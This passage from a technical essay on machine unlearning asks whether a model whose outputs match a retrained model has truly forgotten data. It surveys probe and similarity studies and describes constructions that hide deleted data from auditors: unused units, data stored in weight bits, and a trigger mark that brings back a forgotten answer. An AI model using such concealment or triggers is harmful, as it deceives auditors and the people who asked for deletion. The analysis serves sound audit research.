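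Wu and colleagues developed a similar attack on language models that uses only their output probabilities. If $p$ is the original model's probability for a possible next token and $p'$ the retrained model's, the attack scores the token by

$$\log p'+w(\log p-\log p')$$

where $w$ is greater than 1. Tokens that became less likely after deletion get a higher score. Suppose the original model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.5 and "diabetes" 0.4, while the retrained model gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The original model alone would choose "asthma". With $w=2$, the score is the logarithm of $p^2/p'$, so the attack compares 0.5 for "asthma" with 1.6 for "diabetes" and chooses "diabetes".

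For Phi-1.5, a small language model, Wu and colleagues report these rates of exact reproduction when the attacker already has the first half of each forgotten text:

| Benchmark | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| TOFU | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| WMDP | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |

The gain was smaller for the larger Llama 2 model. On MUSE, for example, the rate rose from 38.4% to 43.8%.

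The first column supports the first premise, since an attacker learns almost nothing from the retrained model alone. The leak requires both models, so this attack does not show that retraining fails to remove influence or knowledge. It does show that retraining fails to remove privacy risk and can even increase it. An unlearned model that matched the retrained one perfectly would be just as useful to the attacker.

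Chourasia and Shah exclude such comparisons from their analysis because the comparisons rely on information published before the deletion request. They argue that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover that information. That may be a fair reading of a developer's duty, but it doesn't help the person whose record an attacker reconstructs. A developer can stop offering an old model through its service but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which has to be in place before the original model is released.

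### What the standard promises to remove

A defender of the standard can reply that untraining, as Triantafillou and colleagues define it, only has to remove the additional knowledge the model gained by training on the forget set. By this definition, a retrained model is behaving as it should if it completes a deleted quotation because it trained on another copy, or infers that City 50337 is Paris.

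This reply answers the objection from repeated and implied facts if the goal is to undo the use of particular data. It is also consistent with the before-and-after attacks, since the additional knowledge is in the old model. It works less well if the forget set affected what is in the retain set, either because the original model wrote some of the retained text or because the forget set influenced other people's decisions to delete their records. Some of the forget set's influence then remains in the data used for retraining, and the developer has to remove or limit it separately.

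The reply also narrows the argument's conclusion. If "the knowledge in question" means knowledge that only the forget set could supply, the first premise holds except for these indirect routes, but matching the retrained model can show only that this additional knowledge is gone. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about a topic has to test the retrained model too, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models.

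## Whether identical outputs can hide retained information, in principle

An engineer can build a network that gives the same output as a retrained model for every possible input and still contains the original model's answer for the forgotten class. So the second premise, that networks that behave alike know the same things, can fail even in its strongest case. But a difference between two networks' hidden layers does not by itself show that either has retained anything.

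### Different representations with nothing retained

Suppose a retrained network has two units in its last hidden layer and two classes left, bird and ship. For one airplane photograph, the units have the values 2 and 1. The bird score is twice the first value minus the second, which is 3. The ship score is twice the second value minus the first, which is 0.

An engineer now replaces the first value with the sum of both, which changes the representation from (2, 1) to (3, 1). To compensate, the engineer changes the bird weights from (2, −1) to (2, −3) and the ship weights from (−1, 2) to (−1, 3). The scores are still 3 and 0. The same trick works with any invertible matrix $A$:

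$$W\phi(x)+b=\big(WA^{-1}\big)\big(A\phi(x)\big)+b$$

The outputs stay the same for every photograph, although the representations differ. The new network has gained no information about airplanes, because the engineer can choose $A$ without looking at one. Probes do no better on the new network than on the old one. If a linear probe multiplies the old values by weights $p$, a probe with weights $pA^{-1}$ gets the same result from the new values.

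*Erased, but Not Gone* proves that a model can give the same outputs as a retrained model on all the training data while its representations of the forget set or the retain set are distributed differently. The engineer's altered network fits that description, so the theorem alone does not prove that matching outputs can hide retained information. The paper calls the theorem "modest" and uses it only to justify looking beyond outputs.

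The proof comes closer to showing retention. It adds a vector $z_0$ only to the representations of photographs in the forget set, choosing $z_0$ so that $Wz_0=0$ and the last layer's scores don't change. Such vectors always exist when the layer has more units than there are classes. With 512 units and ten classes, at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the scores. A network that shifted only the forgotten photographs would have to distinguish them from the rest, so it would retain a record of which ones they were. But the theorem can also hold without such a record, as the engineer's network shows.

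The same caution applies to similarity measurements. *Erased, but Not Gone* compares representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Rotating a representation or rescaling all of it equally does not change the CKA score, but applying other invertible matrices, including the one in the example, can change it without adding information.

Further training can also make two such networks produce different outputs. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that two models that agree on a set of inputs can disagree after one training step on the last layer. The size of the difference depends on the inner products between each model's representations. In the example, the inner product of the airplane's representation with itself is $2^2+1^2=5$ before the change and $3^2+1^2=10$ after it, so a step on that photograph that updates only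 the last layer's weights changes its scores twice as much in the altered network. As with Yu and colleagues' language models, this divergence does not prove that either network has retained information.

### The original answer in an unused unit

An engineer who still has the original network can hide its answer inside the retrained one. The engineer places the two networks side by side, with no connections between them, and adds one more hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. If the retrained network's hidden units also use ReLU, their values are never negative, so they pass through the new layer unchanged. A third unit in the new layer computes the original network's score for "airplane". The weights from this unit to the bird and ship scores are zero, so it doesn't affect them.

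| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Added unit | Bird score | Ship score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Bird | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| Ship | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 6 |

The bird and ship scores exactly match the retrained network's for every possible input, because the added unit's value is always multiplied by zero. But anyone who can see that unit can tell that the first photograph shows an airplane. Connecting the unit to a new "airplane" output with a weight of 1 would restore the original answer, since 7 is higher than 3.

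The second premise is therefore false as a claim about information, even when the outputs are identical. Whether it is also false as a claim about knowledge depends on whether an unused copy of the information counts as knowledge.

An auditor could look for units whose outgoing weights are all zero and delete them. The engineer can prevent this by adding another layer that mixes the values. If that layer adds the third value to the first, (2, 1, 7) becomes (9, 1, 7). The engineer then uses the weights (2, −1, −2) for the bird score and (−1, 2, 1) for the ship score, which again gives 3 and 0. None of these weights is zero, but the airplane score's contributions cancel exactly.

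The auditor could instead look for directions that the last layer ignores. Finding one would not show that the network retained information, because even a network that was actually retrained has hundreds of independent ones if it has 512 units in its last hidden layer and ten classes. The auditor has to find out whether those directions contain information about airplanes, which requires measurements on real networks.

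### Training data written into the weights

A network can also store training data without using them to compute anything. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, imagined a malicious supplier of training code who wants to smuggle out a client's data inside the finished model. One of their methods works as follows:

1. The code trains a model in the normal way.
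2. It compresses and encrypts part of the training data.
3. It overwrites the low-order bits of every weight with the encrypted data.
4. Once the client releases the model, the supplier reads those bits and decrypts them.

The low-order bits are the least significant digits of a number in binary. A standard 32-bit weight has 23 bits for its fraction, so overwriting the lowest 18 changes the weight by no more than about 3%. Song and colleagues found that this hardly affected accuracy:

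| Task | Bits overwritten per weight | Data stored (million bits) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | 18 | 8.3 | 92.89% | 92.75% |
| Classifying faces by gender | 22 | 17.6 | 87.83% | 87.69% |
| Sorting newsgroup posts by topic | 22 | 57.2 | 80.58% | 80.60% |

None of the eight models tested lost more than 0.17 percentage points of accuracy. The stored data was recovered perfectly in every case, and the newsgroup model held 70% of its training set.

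A dishonest developer could use this method after retraining a network without the airplanes. The 8.3 million bits in the CIFAR-10 network would hold about 340 of the deleted photographs, even without compression. Comparing the network's accuracy with that of an honestly retrained model would be very unlikely to reveal them.

Rounding the weights would erase these data. But Song and colleagues also trained networks in which the signs of the weights encoded the data, and ordinary rounding leaves most signs unchanged. On CIFAR-10, encoding data in the signs lowered accuracy by 0.58 percentage points. The pixels of the recovered greyscale photographs differed from the originals by an average of 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

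These experiments compared accuracy rather than individual outputs, and changing the weights normally changes some outputs slightly. Storing the information in an unused unit avoids even that difference. In a fully connected network, a unit in the first hidden layer has 3,072 incoming weights, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The engineer can set those weights to the values of a deleted photograph and the unit's outgoing weights to zero. The network's outputs then match the retrained model's on every input, but anyone with access to the weights can view the photograph.

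In this case, the network retains information about one training example. A copy of one photograph would help it little in recognising other airplanes, whereas a unit that computes the original network's airplane score preserves the ability to recognise them.

### When the outputs determine the weights

The best defence of the second premise comes from identifiability theorems. They show that for some networks, the exact input-output function determines all the weights, apart from a few changes that never affect the function. If a retrained model has this property, another network of the same design can't match its function exactly while computing something different inside.

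The permitted changes are called symmetries. An engineer can always reorder the units in a hidden layer, as long as their connections move with them. In a ReLU network, the engineer can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and its added constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Older networks often used tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. In a tanh network, the engineer can reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights, outgoing weights and constant without changing the network's outputs.

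*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) describes a theorem that Sussmann proved in 1992 about tanh networks with one hidden layer. If such a network is irreducible, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function, then reordering units and reversing signs are the only changes that preserve its function. Almost all weight settings meet this condition.

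Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result to tanh networks with any number of layers. They required that

- no weight is zero;
- the constants added in each layer are not zero and all differ in absolute value;
- the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit is never a fraction with a small denominator.

If two networks meet these conditions and give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers and units, and the same weights up to symmetries. *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* gives Fefferman's full proof, which extends the network's function to complex numbers, where tanh becomes infinite at regularly spaced points. The pattern of these points determines the network's structure and weights, layer by layer.

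A different argument applies to ReLU networks, whose functions consist of flat pieces that meet at folds. Each fold marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off. The folds of first-layer units are straight, but a deeper unit's fold bends where it crosses an earlier unit's fold, by an amount that depends on the weights between the two units.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used this geometry to study single-output networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They proved that every such design with at least two units in each hidden layer has at least one network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and scaling. The comparison covers only "general" networks of the same design, which excludes those with zero weights or units that exactly cancel each other, among others. Almost all networks are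 general.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed how to recover a network's weights by querying it. Their proof requires that the function changes slope at every fold and that the folds of any two connected units cross. Even then, it allows for a negligible set of exceptions. In experiments on small networks, they recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

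Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove the most general result in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. They show that identifiable networks exist for every ReLU design with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. These networks form an open set, so any sufficiently small change to the weights of one produces another. But they also found open sets of ReLU networks that have no removable unit and whose outputs still don't fix their weights.

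The theorems support the second premise when the retrained model is identifiable. If an unlearned network of the same design matches that model on every input, the two networks' hidden units correspond one to one, apart from scale. A linear probe can therefore extract the same information from either network. The networks may still respond differently to further training, as the two networks that compute $6x$ do.

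Even the symmetries can hide information. Nineteen hidden units can be ordered in about $1.2\times10^{17}$ ways, which is more than the number of possible 16-digit account numbers. A developer could therefore encode a deleted account number in the order of the units without changing any output. No ordinary unlearning method would do this by accident.

### Why an unused unit escapes the theorems

The network with the unused airplane unit matches the retrained model on every input but has different weights. The theorems do not rule this out, because the network does not meet their conditions. Fefferman and Markel require every weight to be non-zero. Phuong and Lampert compare networks of the same design, as do Grillo and Montúfar, but the engineer has added units and a layer. In Rolnick and Körding's terms, the airplane unit switches on and off without creating a fold in the output, so the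 unit cannot be detected from the output.

Mixing the values to remove the zero weights doesn't change this, because the airplane score's contributions still cancel exactly, and Phuong and Lampert's conditions exclude such cancellation.

Ordinary training would almost never produce the exact zero weights or perfect cancellations used in these constructions, but redundancy can also arise in other ways. Rolnick and Körding point out that if one unit is always off when an earlier unit is on, small changes to the weight between them have no effect on the output. They show that networks with this extra freedom in their weights are not negligibly rare. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) found that the amount of redundancy varies from one weight setting to another. None of the ReLU theorems shows that a typical trained image classifier is identifiable.

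### Nearly equal outputs and finite tests

The defender's larger problem is that the theorems require exact agreement, which approximate unlearning almost never achieves. Suppose the weight connecting the airplane unit to the bird score is zero, and the engineer raises it to one millionth. The airplane photograph's bird score rises from 3 to 3.000007. Yu and colleagues' distance between the two models' predictions for this photograph would be about $2\times10^{-13}$, far smaller than the distance there would normally be between two honestly retrained networks. The airplane unit still has the value 7, so the original answer is as easy to read as before.

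An identifiability theorem can't rule this out, because the two functions aren't exactly the same. Phuong and Lampert distinguish identifiability from inverse stability, the question of whether networks with nearly equal functions must have nearly equal weights. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to a network's outputs defeats their method.

Exact agreement on a test set is not enough either. Fefferman and Markel assume the outputs are known for any input, and Phuong and Lampert assume they are known throughout a continuous region. A classifier produces 100,000 scores for the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had about 460,000 weights, so 100,000 scores would generally leave many weight settings possible. Rolnick and Körding recover weights from a finite number of queries, but their program chooses each query to locate a fold,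 and the inputs in an ordinary test set aren't chosen for that purpose.

A network can even use the forgotten answer openly on inputs that nobody tests. Suppose the original network's airplane score $a$ is always below 10, and $t$ is 1 if a photograph has a certain mark in its corner and 0 otherwise. The engineer adds a unit that computes

$$\max(0,\;a+10t-10)$$

and connects it to the ship score with a weight of 1. For the airplane photograph, where $a=7$, the unit's value is 0 without the mark and 7 with it. The unmarked photograph gets the retrained model's scores exactly. Adding the mark makes the network answer "ship", while marked birds with an airplane score of 0 get the usual answer. A user who knows about the mark can therefore ask whether a photograph shows an airplane, but a test on unmarked photographs would find a perfect match.

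Song and colleagues did something similar with real classifiers. They added artificial images to the training data, each blank except for one pixel, and chose labels that encoded real training photographs. Anyone who knew how to generate the artificial images could submit them to the network and decode the photographs from its answers. On CIFAR-10, 49,000 such images encoded 25 greyscale photographs and lowered test accuracy by only 0.69 percentage points. The same method recovered 17 training photographs from a network that classified faces by gender, although each answer provided only one bit.

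## What hidden layers of unlearned image classifiers retain

The engineer in these examples hides the airplane score on purpose. Ordinary unlearning methods have no such aim, so it takes measurements to find out whether they leave information about a forgotten class in the hidden layers. The usual tool is a probe. On CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Freeze every weight of the unlearned network.
2. Feed it labelled photographs from all ten classes, airplanes included, and record the last hidden layer's representation of each.
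3. Train a new last layer on these representations and labels.
4. Test the frozen network and its new last layer on fresh photographs.

If the new last layer recognises airplanes and the old one did not, the hidden layers' output still distinguishes airplanes from other classes.

### What probe accuracy can show

A probe may find information that the network does not use to produce its answers. For example, a probe on the engineer's network would soon find the unused airplane unit. To show that a network uses some information, a researcher has to change the part of the representation that encodes it and check whether the answers change.

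A probe may also do much of the learning itself. A photograph of an airplane already contains the information needed to recognize the airplane, and some of that information survives even in layers with random weights. In ResNet-18, the image classifier in most of these studies, the last hidden layer has 512 units, so a linear probe for ten classes has 5,120 weights to adjust. Its training data includes thousands of labelled airplane photographs.

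In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe's success on a language model comes from the model's representations or from the probe itself. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels from the representations. Because the labels are random, a probe that succeeds on this control task has learned them itself. A trustworthy probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task.

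Unlearning researchers can use a more direct control by training the same probe on a retrained network. If the probe recognises airplanes equally well there, its success on the unlearned network is not evidence that anything remains from the original training. A low score is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss information that a more complex classifier would find or that remains only in an earlier layer.

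### Probes on unlearned and retrained networks

Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on the CIFAR-10 networks whose forget accuracy had fallen to zero. They also tried a simpler readout, which calculates the average representation of each class and assigns a photograph to the class with the nearest average. They repeated the experiment for each of the ten classes, with these average accuracies on test photographs of the forgotten class:

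| Network | Own output | Linear probe | Nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 0.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| SVD | 0.0% | 61.8% | 34.5% |

SalUn uses random labelling but changes only the weights most important to the forget set. UNSIR uses artificial noise to damage the network's performance on the forgotten class, then repairs the network on retained data. SVD suppresses the directions in the representation that distinguish the forgotten class, without any training.

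The probe on the retrained network is right 77.4% of the time, although that network was never trained on photographs of the class. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transfer, meaning that features a network learns for some classes also help it recognise others. Only accuracy above that of the retrained network is therefore evidence of retention. For random labels the probe reaches 92.5%, an excess of 15 percentage points. This is substantial, since the probe makes about a third as many errors as on the retrained network. SCRUB, gradient ascent and SVD show no excess.

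The simpler readout learns only ten averages, so its own training can contribute less to the result. With this readout, the excess for random labels grows to 33 points.

The retrained network's score also depends heavily on which classes remain in the data. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The linear probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes was:

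| Classes forgotten | Original | Retrained | Random labels | Gradient ascent plus training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% |
| 3 of 10 | 94.0% | 67.3% | 90.3% | 73.9% |
| 1 of 100 | 75.0% | 85.2% | 79.0% | 67.2% |
| 10 of 100 | 75.9% | 60.9% | 72.1% | 62.3% |
| 1 of 200 | 60.8% | 46.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| 20 of 200 | 66.1% | 30.4% | 57.8% | 54.7% |

With one CIFAR-100 class forgotten, the probe did better on the retrained network than on the original, which had trained on the class. The exact figures are uncertain because they average over only five classes with 100 test photographs each. Transfer can explain the retrained network's high score, but not why it exceeds the original's. Photographs of an unfamiliar class may produce unusual representations, which a probe can learn to recognise as a group. A researcher who looked only at the 79% for random labels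 would conclude that the class had survived unlearning, even though the retrained network, which never trained on the class, scores higher.

The result differs when larger groups of classes are forgotten. The ten CIFAR-100 classes made up two complete families of related classes, so the retrained network had no closely related classes from which to learn useful features. When 20 Tiny ImageNet classes were forgotten, the probe was right 30% of the time on the retrained network and 58% on the network unlearned by random labelling. This is the study's clearest evidence of retention. The two networks also had similar accuracy, at 66.4% and 64.9% on the retained classes and 0% and 1% on the forgotten ones. But Gao and colleagues compared outputs only by accuracy, so these results don't establish that the outputs matched in other ways.

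Pretraining can make a retrained model useless as a control. In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues used a different type of image network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They produced the "retrained" model by fine-tuning this network on nine CIFAR-10 classes. A probe of that model recognised the tenth class, airplanes, 97.7% of the time, against 98.2% for the original model. ImageNet includes photographs of airliners, so such a model has learned about airplanes even if its fine-tuning data contain none.

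### Changing only the last layer

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between outputs and probes to a mismatch between the representation and the last layer. Late in training, classifiers tend to reach a state called neural collapse, in which the representations of each class cluster tightly around their average, the averages spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights for each class point towards that class's average. After unlearning, the weights for the retained classes still pointed towards their class averages, but those for the forgotten class did not. During random labelling, forget accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

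They prove that gradient ascent produces this mismatch if the representations have collapsed and stay fixed. Let $\mu_k$ be the average representation of the forgotten class and $\mu_i$ that of a retained one, measured from the centre of all the classes. The new weights are then

$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\mu_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_i\propto\alpha\mu_i+\beta\mu_k$$

with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's weights now point away from its own photographs, and each retained class's weights lean slightly towards them.

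Suppose there are three classes, whose averages are arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, and take $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.5$. The scores for airplane, bird and ship change as follows:

| Photograph | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.1, −0.1 |
| Bird | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0.25, 0.65, −0.55 |

The network still recognises the bird and can no longer answer "airplane" for the airplane, yet neither photograph's representation has changed at all.

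Gao and colleagues therefore ran the same unlearning methods but let them update only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, random labelling reached 93.4% accuracy on the retained classes and 0% on the forgotten one, slightly better than when it could change the whole network. UNSIR reached 94.5% and 0%, almost the same as the retrained network's 94.7% and 0%. A probe of the hidden layers must score the same on these networks as on the original, because those layers are unchanged.

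An unlearned model can therefore match a retrained model's accuracy even if its hidden layers have lost nothing. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same holds for closer comparisons. Their method, head distillation, also freezes everything except the last layer. It trains that layer to match the original network's probabilities after removing the forgotten class and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. For example, if the forgotten class is "airplane" and the original network gives a photograph 0.90 for "airplane", 0.06 for "bird" and 0.04 for "ship", the new targets are 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "ship".

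Head distillation took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10. Jeon and colleagues compared it with five published methods. It came closest to the retrained network on membership inference, and second closest on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two networks' probabilities. Baumhauer and colleagues' method also works by a linear change to the final scores, and it closely reproduced the average probabilities of retrained networks.

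These results are stronger evidence against the second premise than any probe score, because head distillation leaves the original network's hidden layers unchanged, yet its outputs come close to the retrained network's on more measures than accuracy. But the ranking shows only that head distillation did well compared with other methods, not that its outputs fell within the range of independently retrained networks.

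Gao and colleagues combined existing methods with a remedy that ties each class's last-layer weights to the class's average representation, so that a method can't succeed by turning the weights away. With UNSIR on CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy fell to 31%, far below the 77% it reached on the retrained network, but the network's own accuracy on the forgotten class rose to 13%. The combination removed more from the hidden layer than retraining would, but less from the output. With random labels, the remedy largely prevented forgetting, and the network was still 81% accurate on the class it was supposed to forget.

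### Measuring information layer by layer

A probe on the last hidden layer says nothing about earlier ones. Jeon and colleagues therefore estimate, at every layer, the mutual information between the representation and a label $Y$ that is 1 for photographs of the forgotten class and 0 for all others. With $Z_\ell$ as the representation in layer $\ell$, and $u$, $r$ and $o$ marking the unlearned, retrained and original networks, their information difference index is

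$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell\big[I(Z_\ell^{u};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\big]}{\sum_\ell\big[I(Z_\ell^{o};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\big]}$$

An index of 1 means that the unlearned network holds as much information about the forgotten class as the original, 0 means that it holds as much as the retrained network, and a negative index means that it holds less than the retrained network. Suppose a network's three layers hold 0.46, 0.45 and 0.44 bits of this information in the original, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20 in the retrained network, and 0.46, 0.44 and 0.35 after unlearning. In total, the unlearned network holds 0.20 bits more than the retrained one and the original holds 0.30 bits more, so the index is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67.

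To estimate the information in a layer, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer, replace the layers above with randomly initialised ones, and train these to tell the forgotten class from the rest. The better the new layers do, the higher the estimate. The new layers act as a large nonlinear probe. When the layer being tested is an early one, the probe makes up most of the network, so it can learn to recognise airplanes with little help from the frozen layers. The index is informative because it subtracts the retrained network's estimate.

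These are some of the results for one forgotten class of CIFAR-10. The membership column is the attack's success rate on the forgotten photographs:

| Network | Test accuracy | Membership inference | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 95.6% | 10.6% | 0 |
| SalUn | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.94 |
| Random labels | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 95.1% | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1% | 25.4% | 0.33 |
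| SCRUB | 95.4% | 19.7% | −0.06 |
| CF-10 | 95.0% | 11.6% | −0.06 |
| COLA | 95.4% | 12.6% | 0.01 |

CF-10 fine-tunes only the last ten layers on the retain set. COLA, Jeon and colleagues' own method, first pulls each retained class's representations into a tight cluster, so that the forgotten class's representations collapse into the clusters of other classes.

SalUn and random labelling keep most of the information, but their outputs do not match the retrained network's. The attack succeeds on about a tenth of the forgotten photographs with the retrained network and on almost none with these two. CF-10 and COLA, the two networks within about two points of the retrained one, have an index close to zero. On this dataset, the published methods that came closest to retraining in their outputs also came closest in their hidden layers, as a defender of the second premise would expect. Head distillation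 is the exception, since its hidden layers have an index of 1.

In another example, with five ImageNet classes forgotten, Jeon and colleagues found a membership rate of 10.2% for CF-5, which fine-tunes the last five layers, and 9.4% for the retrained network. Test accuracy was 74.2% for CF-5 and 75.9% for the retrained network. The outputs nearly matched by these measures, but CF-5 had an index of 0.70. The membership rate had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the five runs, so some of the agreement may be luck.

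Jeon and colleagues also ran an ordinary probe with much less data, training new last layers on a random 2% of CIFAR-10, or about 100 photographs per class. Accuracy on the forgotten class was at most 41% for the retrained network and over 82% for the networks unlearned with random labels and SalUn. This gap of more than 40 points is far wider than the 15-point gap that Gao and colleagues found with all the training data. A probe trained on few examples relies more on the features already in the hidden layers, so it better distinguishes unlearned networks from retrained ones.

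### Similarity to a population of retrained networks

The index is zero for the retrained network by definition, so it doesn't show how far a second retrained network would be from the first, which makes a small difference hard to interpret. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, encountered a version of this problem on a much larger scale when they removed 100 to 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from three types of network. For 100 random classes and the ResNet-50 network, the unlearned networks approached the retrained one in accuracy, but all of them had representations more similar to the original network's than to the retrained network's. The methods also ranked differently on representations than on accuracy.

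This is weaker evidence of retention than it seems. An unlearned network starts from the original's weights, while the retrained one starts from random weights, so the unlearned network is likely to be more similar to the original whether or not it retains anything about the forgotten classes. The useful comparison is with the similarity between two retrained networks. The output match was also loose. Kim and colleagues score it by multiplying four terms, each equal to 1 minus the gap between the two networks' accuracies on one set of images, so a gap of two percentage points on all four sets still gives $0.98^4\approx0.92$.

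The researchers rightly point out that if an engineer removes classes at random, related ones usually remain, so the retrained network may need almost the same features as the original. They therefore also remove classes that resemble those in a separate image collection, and test how well the network's representations sort that collection. Retraining should then change the features more, which makes it easier to see when an unlearning method fails to change them.

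*Erased, but Not Gone* supplies the missing comparison on CIFAR-10. It trained ten networks without airplanes, each with a different seed, and kept another retrained network aside as a check. All ten together took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The measure of similarity is CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}$$

Each row of $X$ is one network's representation of a photograph, minus the average representation, and $Y$ contains the other network's representations of the same photographs. Each entry of $XX^\top$ measures how similar the first network's representations of two photographs are. CKA measures how closely these similarities match between the two networks, and is 1 if they are the same apart from scale.

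For airplane photographs, the similarity between retrained networks ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. The network kept aside averaged 0.80, comfortably inside the range. The methods that reduced forget accuracy to practically zero without wrecking the network did worse:

| Network | Retain accuracy | Membership inference | CKA with retrained networks | Probe accuracy on airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
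| Original | 98.4% | 81.1% | 0.58 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 98.7% | 26.3% | 0.80 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 99.0% | 40.2% | 0.52 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 97.4% | 4.9% | 0.60 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 98.4% | 10.8% | 0.63 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 96.9% | 11.0% | 0.63 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 97.9% | 4.2% | 0.09 | 74.7% |

To check that these gaps were not due to the particular ten seeds, *Erased, but Not Gone* resampled the ten networks 10,000 times and recalculated the range each time. Every unlearned network fell outside the range in all 10,000 resamples, while the held-out retrained network did so in 0.09% of them.

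Having different representations from a retrained network doesn't by itself show that an unlearned network still has knowledge of airplanes. SCRUB is less similar to the retrained networks than even the original is, but a probe detects airplanes no more easily in it than in a retrained one. POUR-P, which alters only the last hidden layer, has one of the highest similarity scores, but its airplanes are the most recoverable. For judging what a network has retained, the probe is more relevant than the similarity score.

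The outputs did not match either. The membership rate was 26.3% for the retrained network, 40.2% for SCRUB and between 4% and 11% for the others. An auditor could have distinguished these networks from a retrained one from their outputs alone. The results show that a network can pass an accuracy test and still differ internally from a retrained one, but not whether such differences remain when the outputs do match.

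The measured similarities depend on the networks' starting weights and on the choice of layer. The CIFAR-10 networks, including the retrained ones, started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which has no airplane class. The retrained networks were therefore still never trained on labelled airplanes, but their shared starting point probably makes them more alike than random initial weights would, so an unlearned network can more easily fall outside their range. In the first three of the four stages that *Erased, but Not Gone* examined, even the original network had a similarity of about 0.9 to a retrained network, and a clear gap appeared only in the last stage. The early layers apparently learn much the same features with or without airplanes.

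The probe scored 45% on a retrained network here, compared with 77% in Gao and colleagues' study and at most 41% in Jeon and colleagues' study. All three studies used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, but they trained their networks and probes differently, so a score from one can't serve as the baseline for another.

Despite these differences, all three studies found that SCRUB left no more recoverable information than retraining when it removed one CIFAR-10 class. The two that tested random labels and SalUn found that both methods left much more. SCRUB did worse on harder tasks. Jeon and colleagues gave it an index of 0.52 on ImageNet. When Gao and colleagues used it to remove 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, their probe was right 57% of the time on the resulting network and 30% of the time on the retrained one.

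### Individual records and faces

Someone who asks for deletion usually wants a few records removed, not a whole class. *RULER* tests this case, mainly on ten collections of tabular data such as incomes and medical records. It used four unlearning methods to remove a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the records from small networks. For the forgotten records, it then measured the cosine similarity between the unlearned and retrained networks, and compared it with the median for retained records.

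Forgotten records were slightly further from their place in the retrained network than retained records were in all 12 combinations of method and forget set, and the difference was statistically significant in ten. The average gap ranged from 0.0008 to 0.0047 on a scale where identical directions score 1.

Such small gaps are sensitive to how they are calculated and how the networks are trained. When *RULER* subtracted the mean for retained records instead of the median, only three of the 12 results remained significant and five changed sign. The main experiments also processed all the data in every training step, which is unusual. With ordinary batches, the gap became positive for three of the four methods. The measure requires the original and retrained networks to share a seed, and batches introduce differences unrelated to forgetting.

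The outputs passed only loose tests. Membership inference averaged within five points of chance, and the classifiers kept their accuracy on other records. *RULER* found no risk that an attacker could exploit by seeing only the classifier's outputs. This is weak evidence that networks with matching outputs retain individual records.

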